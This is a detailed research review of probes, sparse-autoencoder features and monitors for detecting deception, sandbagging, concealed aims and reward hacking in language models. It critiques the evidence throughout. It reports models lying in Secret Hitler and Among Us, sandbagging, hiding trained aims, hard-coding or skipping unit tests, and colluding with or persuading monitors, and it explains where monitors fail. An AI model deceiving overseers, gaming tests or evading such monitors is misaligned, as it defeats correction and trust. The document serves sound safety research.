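Gupta's team tested Apollo's two probes on responses that deceive nobody. In some, the model was sarcastic or played a game of "wrong answers only". In others, it translated an employee's false claim of illness into Spanish, or played an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse. Both probes often flagged these responses. Some of the sarcastic answers are false, but the model lies to nobody when it translates someone else's claim, so a flag on the translation comes from the content of the text.

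Von Klinski's team found a less obvious confusion, in which a probe could tell true answers from false ones by their prompts. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer simple factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a conspiracy theorist. They then placed the true and false answers under the same character prompt to remove this cue. A separate test put truth and obedience in conflict. For example, it asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, where the true answer, "(13)", broke the rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it.

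| Test on Llama 3.3 70B (AUROC) | Apollo, contrasting instructions | Apollo, role-play scenarios | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false answers, each under its own prompt | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Both under the character's prompt | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.976 |
| True answer breaks a formatting rule | 0.170 | 0.393 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.170 means that the probe scored the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive in 83% of pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn honesty as one of the rules they must follow, so lying and breaking a rule produce similar hidden states. Apollo's training pairs may have contributed to this, because telling the truth violates an instruction to be dishonest.

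The same confusion could explain an error that Natarajan and colleagues found in a smaller model. The prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When the model truthfully answered a question about known software faults in the 737 MAX, a probe of the kind Apollo used flagged the answer as deceptive.

The new probe in the table learned from elementary facts, but its training data included prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer. Obeying those prompts meant answering falsely, so the probe had to learn truth rather than obedience. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since von Klinski's team designed the training data to keep it from confusing the two. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the characters were not in the training data. But all of these answers are plainly true or false,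 while a trader who leaves a tip out of a report might not state anything false.

Some evidence suggests that probes trained on instructed lies detect more than the instruction to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where unrelated directions would have about 0.01. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. Spontaneous lies therefore make better training data, though they are harder to collect and label.

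Luikham also found that a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt. A monitor for this model would therefore have to wait until the answer was under way.

### One probe for each kind of deception

If lies differ this much, a single probe may not detect them all. Natarajan's team varied the contrasting instructions to target 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment, white lies and forged evidence. They trained a probe for each kind on Gemma 2 9B and tested the probes on ten datasets.

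| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The best single probe gained 0.032, while choosing the best one for each dataset gained 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound, because the team chose each probe after seeing its test results, and the best of 16 probes will score well partly by luck. To check how much was luck, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The probe for that kind beat Apollo's in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight, so the probes are less specialised than their names suggest.

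The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect intent, since changing the facts made little difference. But the results on obedience could also mean that the probes detect disobedience, because changing an instruction changes what counts as disobeying it.

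They advise deciding which kind of deception matters most in a given deployment and using a probe for it. For sandbagging, instructions about concealment worked best and raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657, which is still poor. This approach also doesn't help against a kind of deception that nobody expected. Running all 16 probes would cover more, but if each flags 1% of harmless responses, together they could flag up to 16%.

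### Choosing directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars kept the training data fixed and restricted what the probe could read. They trained on role-played lies in Llama-3.1-8B and tested on insider trading and sandbagging. They computed the top 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and searched for the ones that helped a probe transfer.

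With some labelled test data to guide the search, about 15 components were enough to raise AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports, and about 14 raised it from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The training data therefore contained a direction that worked in the new settings, but ordinary probe training did not produce it. The components with the largest weights in the ordinary probe were not the ones that transferred.

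A real monitor has no labelled examples of the deception it must detect, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components by their meaning. They showed GPT-5-mini the training examples at both ends of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful that contrast would be elsewhere. One component separated denying or deflecting from giving details. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports (78% of the possible gain) and 0.662 on sandbagging (25%).

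SAE features play only a small part in this work. Yoo and Skapars found that later components matched the directions in an SAE's dictionary less closely. They used this to justify stopping at 100 components, arguing that later ones would be harder to interpret. They did not train a probe on the SAE features themselves.

Still, the method is close to the fairer test that Marks proposed after Google DeepMind's jailbreak experiment. The gain of 0.175 on insider trading is much larger than what Kantamneni's team got from choosing features by their labels, but this gain comes from one model and one training set.

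### FAR.AI's case for reading the model's internals

Despite these failures, the deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues that detectors should read a model's internal states. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) begins with a three-stage threat. A model acquires harmful aims and hides them, passes its safety evaluation by deceiving the evaluators, and then does harm once deployed, for instance by poisoning the training data of its successors. A reliable lie detector would let developers find this deception during evaluation, correct the model and test it again.

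The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the first one's output. FAR.AI's team thinks this needs a monitor that is both trustworthy and capable, and built models to show how each condition can fail. One accurately judged whether transcripts were safe, except that it always called them safe when a copy of itself had helped with biological weapons. Another cheated on a programming task and persuaded a weaker monitor to accept the solution, even though the monitor had been warned about that kind of cheating. A third had a hidden tendency to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics, and convincingly denied it when a monitor questioned it.

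A model that deceives strategically has to keep its story consistent across many situations. FAR.AI's team argues that it therefore needs a strong internal representation of the truth and of its own deception. A probe can read these without being as capable as the model, and because a linear probe has no goals, the model cannot persuade it to collude.

The team concedes that a probe may learn the wrong representation, and that language models may handle unfamiliar cases better because they have broader knowledge of the world. It also expects ordinary training to make it harder for a model to hide from a probe than from a monitor that reads its output. This argument covers only models that have something to hide, so a model that does not treat a harmful act as wrong might not set off a deception probe.

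Even if a model's activations contain information about deception, that information may not take the same form each time. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, though no part of the program represents that attack. They expect simple, reflexive lies to work through separate mechanisms, and consider it an open question whether strategic lies share one. The results so far suggest only partial overlap. An SAE could then help by supplying many candidate directions without anyone having to list the kinds of deception in advance, but only if features labelled "deception" are active when a model actually lies.

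## Features labelled "deception" in a lying game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put language models in a game where lying was the easiest way to win and checked whether features labelled for deception became active. Most stayed inactive, and turning such features up or down rarely stopped the lies. They conclude that current safety tools cannot detect strategic lying, but their small pilot study provides too little evidence for so broad a claim.

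### The game and its lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win and makes it the leader of the Fascist party, who wins by being elected president. It then gives a scripted record of five rounds. In the sixth, the model is the leading candidate, and two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. A rule forbids lying, but nobody enforces it, and the new president can pardon offenders. Because the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly, the test isn't evidence that models lie spontaneously, as the researchers acknowledge.

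All 38 models lied at least once, though each had up to 30 trials in which to do so. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial, while Grok 3 lied in two trials out of ten. Models also lied in a version that replaced the political parties with snails and slugs.

Lies in this game are easy to label because the prompt states the model's true role. It is less clear whether the model has any deceptive aim of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that personas and goals supplied in the prompt changed how models deceived, but its experiments did not establish that the models had deceptive goals of their own. A monitor should still be able to detect a bluff that the prompt encourages.

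### Which features were active

The team could read features only in models with a public dictionary. It used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Goodfire's dictionaries for two sizes of Llama, but it describes the activity of individual deception features only for Gemma 2.

The team found the features by searching their labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four features were inactive during most of the lies: those labelled for deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

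The paper gives no counts, so "most" could mean 60% or 99%. It also doesn't specify which tokens the team read or how strong an activation had to be to count. An appendix describes two of the four inactive features as "consistently flagged", though this may refer only to the label search.

The choice of features also weakens the result. There is little reason to expect a feature for misinformation in the news to be active when a player claims to be a Liberal. The secrecy feature may have been active because the rules are full of secret loyalties and hidden roles, not because the player was lying. It might have been just as active for an honest Liberal, but the team doesn't report that comparison.

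A similar experiment that did compare the two sides was more encouraging. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play a text version of the video game of the same name, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion. They used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to pick the features that differed most between instructions to answer honestly and dishonestly, then measured how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates.

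| Feature label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The second feature has the kind of label that DeLeeuw's team searched for, and it separated the two roles fairly well. However, besides lying, impostors also have different instructions and available actions from crewmates, and the feature may partly reflect those differences. The feature that scored exactly 0.5 was probably never active in the game, since a feature that is always zero cannot rank anything.

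### Text about deception and acts of deception

The feature for "contexts involving deception" had an AUROC of 0.182, meaning that it was usually higher for the crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to people analysing deception rather than to people deceiving. That would make sense, because crewmates have to work out who is lying.

This difference may not show in a feature's label, because the label comes from the texts on which the feature is most active. Words such as "lie" or "betray" are common in texts about deception but usually absent from lies themselves. When the leader of the slugs claims to be a snail, it uses the same words as an honest snail. If an honest snail then accuses someone of lying, a feature for the topic of deception will be active on the accusation and inactive on the lie, which is the opposite of what a monitor needs.

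A feature that tracked the model's own deception would have to respond to a conflict between what the model states and what it represents as true. Researchers can test for this by keeping the words the same and changing only whether they are true. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did this with two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having one of those goals, which was a lie for the model that had it and the truth for the other. A probe on raw activations separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

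The words could not have revealed the lie, so the information must have come from the hidden states. But this probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens, trained on more than 150,000 labelled transcripts. A single sparse feature may not contain the same information.

By contrast, some detectors that perform well may detect deception only in the text a model reads. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests how AI agents deceive under pressure, used linear probes on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it read records of what Gemini had done. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, although GLM was only reading about Gemini's deception.

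### Turning the features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies in the snail version of the game. They steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception, identity and similar concepts, at strengths from full suppression to the maximum. The model kept claiming to be a snail, even when the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was fully suppressed or at maximum strength. Turning down a feature for bananas, however, did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

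An appendix lists some exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. Turning up a feature labelled as representing linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions, an effect the label does not suggest.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used the same dictionary to steer features for deception and role-play, including the one for tactical deception, while Llama answered questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. The features therefore affect some answers, but repeating a misconception is not the same as lying, and amplifying the features may simply have made Llama's answers worse in general.

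*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* shows why deception features need to be compared with unrelated ones. Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to underperform on a multiple-choice test, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Suppressing a feature labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" recovered 24.7% of the lost accuracy. Suppressing a feature for probability word problems recovered 26.3%, and amplifying one for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which is equivalent to recovering 22% of the loss. Steering may therefore have only disrupted the model's selection of wrong answers.

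In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) selected features partly by their effects rather than by labels alone. A transcoder resembles an SAE and uses sparse features to reproduce what an MLP computes. The team told Qwen3-4B to keep a word secret, then asked for it. They selected 112 features that could change whether the model revealed the word. Suppressing the ten that appeared most often made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it secret.

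This effect is much stronger than the one DeLeeuw's team found, but the task is also much easier. Lim and colleagues count any failure to reveal the word as deception, even though a model that openly refuses is following its instructions without deceiving anyone. Amplifying the ten features also made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had kept it secret, so amplifying them doesn't reliably make the model more secretive.

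A feature may still work as a monitor when steering with it fails, because it can be active when a model lies without causing the lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's best features separated impostors from crewmates, but steering with them either had no effect or made the model hallucinate.

Labels remain a problem for monitoring because the useful features may have names nobody would search for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to identify which models were hiding their abilities. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal tended to appear more often in two of the sandbagging models than in ordinary Llama. The researchers were divided on how much SAEs would have helped the team. *Modelling the oversight of deceptive interpretability agents* reports that language models that label features can mislabel them on purpose.

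### Unlabelled patterns and trained probes

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a 70B Llama model 149 insider-trading prompts and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found it without making it, or refused. They compared the average activation of every feature between trades and refusals. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters in two-dimensional plots that place similar activation patterns close together. The team concluded that unlabelled patterns might help assess risk.

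However, the experiment compares trading with refusing, and a model can trade on a tip without lying about it. The features that best separated the groups included ones for securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may only reflect what the text is about. With about 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features will also separate the groups by chance. The team did not test the pattern on new prompts.

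A trained SAE probe would probably have worked better than checking features by name. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained one on Llama-3.1-8B. In a typical example, the prompt contains a log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response admits the incident and the other denies it. They selected 1,598 features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit" and took each feature's maximum, minimum and mean over the response. A logistic regression on these values had an AUROC of 0.903.

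Features labelled for deception can therefore be informative in combination, even if most are unreliable alone. But a probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.993 when trained on the same 3,250 examples. It also did much better than the SAE probe with only 300 training examples, where preselected features should have helped most. Part of the gap may come from restricting the SAE probe to features with suitable labels, since Moustafa and colleagues used SAE features without that restriction and found them about as good as raw activations. Other models wrote the responses, so Llama was again reading lies instead of telling them.

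### Concealment and confession

In 2026, an independent researcher looked for features of concealment without relying on labels. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in the system that grades its answers and to hide that aim. The researcher used 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts. In each pair, one response concealed the aim and the other confessed it. The researcher averaged the hidden states over each response and passed the averages through an SAE with 65,536 features.

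With that many features, an ordinary 5% significance test would produce about 3,300 false discoveries if none of the features differed. The researcher therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of features, and required a p-value below about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Forty-three features passed, all more active in the concealing responses. The count may be slightly too high, because one of the five examples listed as passing has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold.

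The difference appeared when the model read the responses alone and disappeared when the researcher included the whole conversation, perhaps because both versions share a prompt and averaging over it hides the difference. A monitor could average over the response tokens only, but the hidden states at those tokens would still depend on the earlier conversation. The published code does not test this case, because it removes the earlier conversation from the input.

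The model was reading finished responses rather than hiding its aim from a user. One of the 43 features is active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on responses that begin by praising the question. Both can help a model dodge a question, but they also appear in honest answers.

To check how much of the difference came from the text itself, the researcher gave the same responses to ordinary Llama, which had not learned to hide this aim. The feature for praising the question still showed half the difference it had shown in the trained model. Another feature showed a clear difference in the trained model and almost none in ordinary Llama, which makes it a better candidate for tracking concealment. But the pairs appear to come from the data used to train the model to conceal, so the model may just have become sensitive to their wording.

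### Why a significant difference is not a detector

A significance test asks whether a difference between two groups could easily be due to chance. A detector has to classify individual responses, which requires the groups to overlap very little. For two groups of n responses each, the test statistic is approximately

t = d √(n / 2)

where d is the gap between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. With enough responses, even a tiny gap becomes significant. With n = 3,573, the strict threshold requires t to be about 4.95, which corresponds to a d of only 0.12.

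If the activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d also determines how well a feature works as a detector. Real feature activations are often zero, so the following figures are rough estimates.

| Detector | d | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that only just passes | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.4% |
| Most significant feature among the listed examples | 0.27 | 0.58 | 2% |
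| 43 independent features, each with d = 0.2 | 1.31 | 0.82 | 16% |

The most significant of the listed features has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, yet by this estimate it would catch only 2% of the concealing responses while flagging 1% of the confessions. Combining all 43 features would help, but less than one would expect from the table if several respond to the same evasive phrases. The combination would also need testing on new responses, including ordinary conversations where the model has nothing to hide.

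The *AgentDecept* probe separated its groups far better, but it still detected only 18.9% of the records containing falsification at a 1% false-positive rate, and 56.8% at 2%.

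## Reward hacking tracked token by token in fine-tuned models

Sparse features can also show how one model differs from another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared normal and misaligned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and found a feature whose activation separated them perfectly. Its activation also rose in some models that still passed the behavioural test. But these results describe whole models, averaged over many prompts. In March 2026, three researchers in Berlin looked for a similar signal at each token of individual responses from models trained to game their evaluations.

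### A feature that separates misaligned models

Betley and colleagues showed that GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, and named this emergent misalignment. Wang's team found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

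To find out what had changed inside the models, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. For each feature i it computed

Δ_i = (mean activation after fine-tuning) − (mean activation before)

over the tokens of 44 test prompts, one of which asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. The team steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest is a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

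The rise in this feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error, and the average over a single prompt was enough to classify them accurately. The perfect score is partly a result of the selection method, because the team had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. However, the feature also rose in models trained on subtly wrong health advice, which were not used in the ranking.

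Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found similar features in Llama and Qwen. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. Most of the 200 features that increased the most were unrelated to alignment. They tracked things like the structure of a conversation, so a monitor built from the largest increases alone would mostly detect formatting. The team picked about 30 candidates per model by their labels, and 20% of these could make an aligned model misaligned. The size of a feature's increase did not predict whether it could do this.

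Two of the OpenAI researchers later acknowledged this weakness. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, pointed out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour, and that the method needs two closely related models. Their alternative uses one model and pairs of good and bad completions of the same prompt. For a feature with direction d, it estimates how much less likely a completion would become without that feature:

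δ ≈ −(g · d) ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the hidden state, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the completion, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in a. A feature gets a high score only if it is unusually active and pushes the model towards that completion. The researchers kept the features whose scores differed most between bad and good completions. More of these features could steer the model than of those whose activation had risen most.

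This calculation needs a finished completion, so it can help choose features for a monitor but cannot run as one. The features it finds could also cause false alarms. The same feature, which the researchers called "provocative", ranked first for both broad misalignment and telling users what they want to hear. On ordinary text, it is most active on heated political argument.

### Warning before the behavioural test

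Wang and colleagues then varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature had risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They trained a separate model for each percentage, so the results show that the feature rose at a lower share of bad data than misalignment did, but not that it rises earlier in one model's training.

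A company whose model passed every test would also have trouble telling this warning from a false alarm, but a model trained to cheat provides some evidence that the warning can be right. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that modify or skip unit tests, or hard-code the expected results. These are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a grading rule without doing the intended task. The resulting model also scored 0% for misalignment, and the feature was more active than before, though less so than in the models trained on bad advice. In other tests, the model was more likely than one trained on honest code to state results that required tools it did not have, remove safety checks while optimising a system, and invent facts about events after its training.

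The toxic persona feature also barely rose when GPT-4o began to give somewhat misaligned and often incoherent answers after a few steps of fine-tuning on text written by people. The team thinks this is a different effect. If so, a monitor would need a different feature to detect it. A monitor might also track features that become less active, such as the helpful assistant persona features described in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, which fall after training on bad advice.

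Only one of these experiments resembles a runtime monitor. In it, the toxic persona feature's highest activation in a prompt separated jailbreaks that ask for a transgressive persona from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Detecting a request for such a persona is easier than detecting that the model has adopted one. In the feature's top examples, the most active tokens were often not the ones that best revealed misalignment, so a reviewer who looked only at the most active token could miss the reason for an alarm.

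### From hidden state to verdict

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tried to score single responses. They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained six adapters for each model, on data with 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% reward-hacking examples. These examples came from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the grading of mostly harmless tasks, for instance by stuffing in keywords. The rest of the data came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers.

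The team trained its monitor only on hidden states from the 0% adapter ("control") and the 100% adapter ("hack"). For the token at position t and layer l, the monitor computes

p(t, l) = σ(w_l · PCA_l(Std_l(SAE_l(h(t, l)))) + b_l)

The steps, from the inside out, are:

1. The SAE turns the hidden state h into 8,000 feature activations.
2. Std rescales each feature to a common mean and spread, so that features with large activations don't dominate.
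3. PCA, or principal component analysis, replaces the features with a smaller number of principal components.
4. A logistic regression with weights w and constant b turns the components into a probability of "hack".

The monitor then averages over all T tokens of the reasoning, or of the answer if the model writes no reasoning, and over the last four layers:

m(l) = (p(1, l) + … + p(T, l)) / T

P(hack) = (m(1) + m(2) + m(3) + m(4)) / 4

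It flags the response if P(hack) is at least 0.5.

An average over all tokens can hide a short cheat. If 80% of the tokens score 0.2 and the 20% that contain the cheat score 0.9 in every layer, P(hack) is 0.34 and the monitor misses it. The average is also complete only when the reasoning or answer is finished. That is early enough to block the answer if the model reasons first, but too late if it answers directly. A live monitor could use the running average instead, but the paper doesn't measure how accurate that would be partway through.

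The choice of layers may also matter. Vetter and colleagues found persona and safety features most clearly in middle layers, while features for output structure dominated the later layers they examined. The last four layers may therefore reveal more about how an answer is written than about the model's goal.

### What PCA does to the features

PCA makes it harder for a reviewer to see which feature caused an alarm. Suppose one component is

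c = 0.6 × "keyword stuffing" + 0.8 × "bulleted list"

A response with keyword stuffing at 4 and no list gives c = 2.4, and so does an honest response with a bulleted list at 3 and no keyword stuffing. The classifier can separate the two only if another component differs.

An engineer could partly undo this. PCA and the logistic regression are both linear, so together they amount to one weight per feature. If V is the matrix whose columns are the components, the weights on the rescaled features are

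u = V w

and each feature's contribution to an alarm is its rescaled activation times its weight. But a component usually draws on thousands of features, so the explanation would still be too long to read easily. The paper reports no such weights and gives no labels for its features. In practice, this monitor produces a probability and no readable reason.

The paper also doesn't show that the SAE is useful here, because it has no baseline that feeds the raw hidden states into the same rescaling, PCA and logistic regression. Raw probes matched or beat SAE probes in most of the tests described earlier, so they might well do so on this task.

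### Agreement with GPT-4o

To check the monitor, Wilhelm and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each answer as either exploiting the evaluation or honestly attempting the task. They treated these labels as ground truth and computed the monitor's F1 score for direct answers.

| Reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
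| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores of 0.76 to 0.95 on the four mixed adapters are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say which class is positive or how many answers GPT-4o put in each. They do suggest good transfer, since the monitor was not trained on those adapters. The control adapter's F1 of 1.000 would be impossible if hacking were the positive class and that adapter never hacked, because there would be no true positives. The positive class in that row may instead be honest answers, or the figure may be an average over both classes.

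The missing class sizes matter because F1 can be high even for a monitor that can't distinguish the classes. If 83% of an adapter's answers were in the positive class, a monitor that labeled every answer positive would score 0.907, exactly Falcon's result at 5%. Several scores also repeat to three decimals, such as Falcon's 0.868 at both 10% and 90%, which may mean the test set was small.

The comparison with GPT-4o also cannot support one of the paper's main claims, that the monitor often detects hacking when the output still looks benign. GPT-4o judges only the output, so whenever the monitor flags an answer that GPT-4o judged honest, the flag counts as an error in the F1 score. The paper has no other evidence that the monitor was right in these cases.

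### Two adapters or two kinds of answer

The training labels are an even bigger problem. Each token was labeled "hack" or "control" according to the adapter that produced it, so tokens in the hack adapter's honest answers counted as "hack". The classifier therefore learned to tell which adapter was running. The adapters were trained on different datasets, and any lasting effect of those datasets on tone, format or length would help the classifier tell them apart. Probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset had failed on new prompts for the same reason.

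The average score rises with the share of reward-hacking data, almost steadily in Falcon and Llama and with some flattening in Qwen. This is equally consistent with a monitor that detects hacking and one that measures how much a model has learned from School of Reward Hacks. Telling these apart would require checking whether hacking answers from a single mixed adapter, such as the 50% one, score higher than its honest answers. The F1 scores come close to this test, but they don't settle the question without the class sizes.

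A company could still use a detector of bad adapters to check whether bad data had slipped into a newly fine-tuned model's training, much as it might use OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Such an audit can average over hundreds of responses, whereas a runtime monitor has to judge each response separately. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. The control adapter's perfect F1 suggests few false alarms on the test prompts, but that adapter also supplied the classifier's examples of normal behaviour. A harmless adapter trained on legal documents or customer service would be a harder test.

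### Early in Llama, late in Qwen

Wilhelm and colleagues also followed the score through the reasoning. They asked for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens of reasoning and averaged p(hack) in blocks of 64 tokens. Each model had its own pattern:

| Model | Course of the score during reasoning |
|---|---|
| Llama | High early, then gradually falling |
| Qwen | Rising strongly towards the end |
| Falcon, 5% or 10% hacking data | Rising late |
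| Falcon, more hacking data | More even throughout |

They measured the shift with

Δ_late = (mean score in the last 10% of tokens) − (mean score in the first 10%)

which is negative for a signal concentrated at the start and positive for one concentrated at the end. They also fitted a line to the last 20% of tokens. The patterns were similar at every reasoning length, and the share of hacking data mainly changed their strength.

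The difference between the models greatly affects how much time a monitor leaves to respond. An alarm in the first tenth of the reasoning would leave most of the reasoning time, but at 100 tokens per second, one in the last tenth of 512 tokens would leave about half a second at most. Either alarm would come before the final answer, so software could still withhold that answer. But an early alarm tuned on Llama would probably miss many cases on Qwen, and the paper gives no way to predict which pattern a new model will have.

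The timing is harder to interpret as evidence about hacking. The researchers take the early signal as evidence of a broad shift in the model's policy rather than a decision made at the end. But if the classifier recognises the adapter, a high score at the start may only mean that reasoning starts differently under Llama's two adapters. The researchers did not mark where in a response the cheating starts, so they cannot show that the score rises before it.

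### What longer reasoning did to the score

The team also compared answers given after reasoning with direct answers from the same adapters. In Llama and Falcon, reasoning raised the average score of adapters trained with 5% or 10% hacking data. In Qwen, scores rose less or fell. Adapters with 50% or 90% hacking data changed little because their scores were already high, and the control adapter's score stayed low at every length. The researchers conclude that reasoning can amplify hacking in a partly misaligned model, though they describe the evidence as correlational.

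Even this is uncertain for two reasons. First, the results are percentage changes, which exaggerate increases from a low starting score. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 is 50%, while the same step from 0.80 to 0.85 is about 6%, so the 5% and 10% adapters would show the largest effect even if every score rose equally. Second, the comparison covers different kinds of text, because the monitor averages over the reasoning tokens when the model reasons and over the answer when it doesn't. A higher score may just mean that the adapters are easier to tell apart when they reason. Scoring the final answer in both cases would have removed this difference.

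Some later accounts claim much more than the experiment showed. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says the effect turns reasoning into a "highly sensitive, unmaskable diagnostic signal", but Wilhelm's team never tested whether a model could mask it.

### Labels for what the model did

A later study, *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), labelled individual attempts at programming problems. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve each problem, and its code was run against tests after each turn. The model could rewrite the tests in one version of the task and only read them in the other. GPT-5.4 judged from the final files whether each attempt had taken a shortcut, such as weakening a test or hard-coding the expected outputs. All the labelled attempts came from the same model, so the probe could not succeed by recognising an adapter. Jiang's team also compared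 attempts only within the same problem, so the probe could not succeed by recognising problems where cheating was more likely.

The probe reads raw hidden states from two layers, scores each token and averages the eight highest scores. The team trained it on finished turns and tested it on partly written ones.

| Share of the final turn written | AUROC, all problems | Model could edit the tests | Model could only read the tests |
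|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

This is better evidence for an early signal, because the labels describe what the model did. However, the model sometimes starts the work before the final turn. The hidden states also carry information from earlier turns, and about half of the whole episode is already over at the 10% mark of the final turn. Jiang and colleagues also note that their results don't establish that the probe can detect cheating before it happens. By the middle of the turn, the model may already have written the lines that cheat. In the read-only version, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment, so the probe may partly be responding to those comments.

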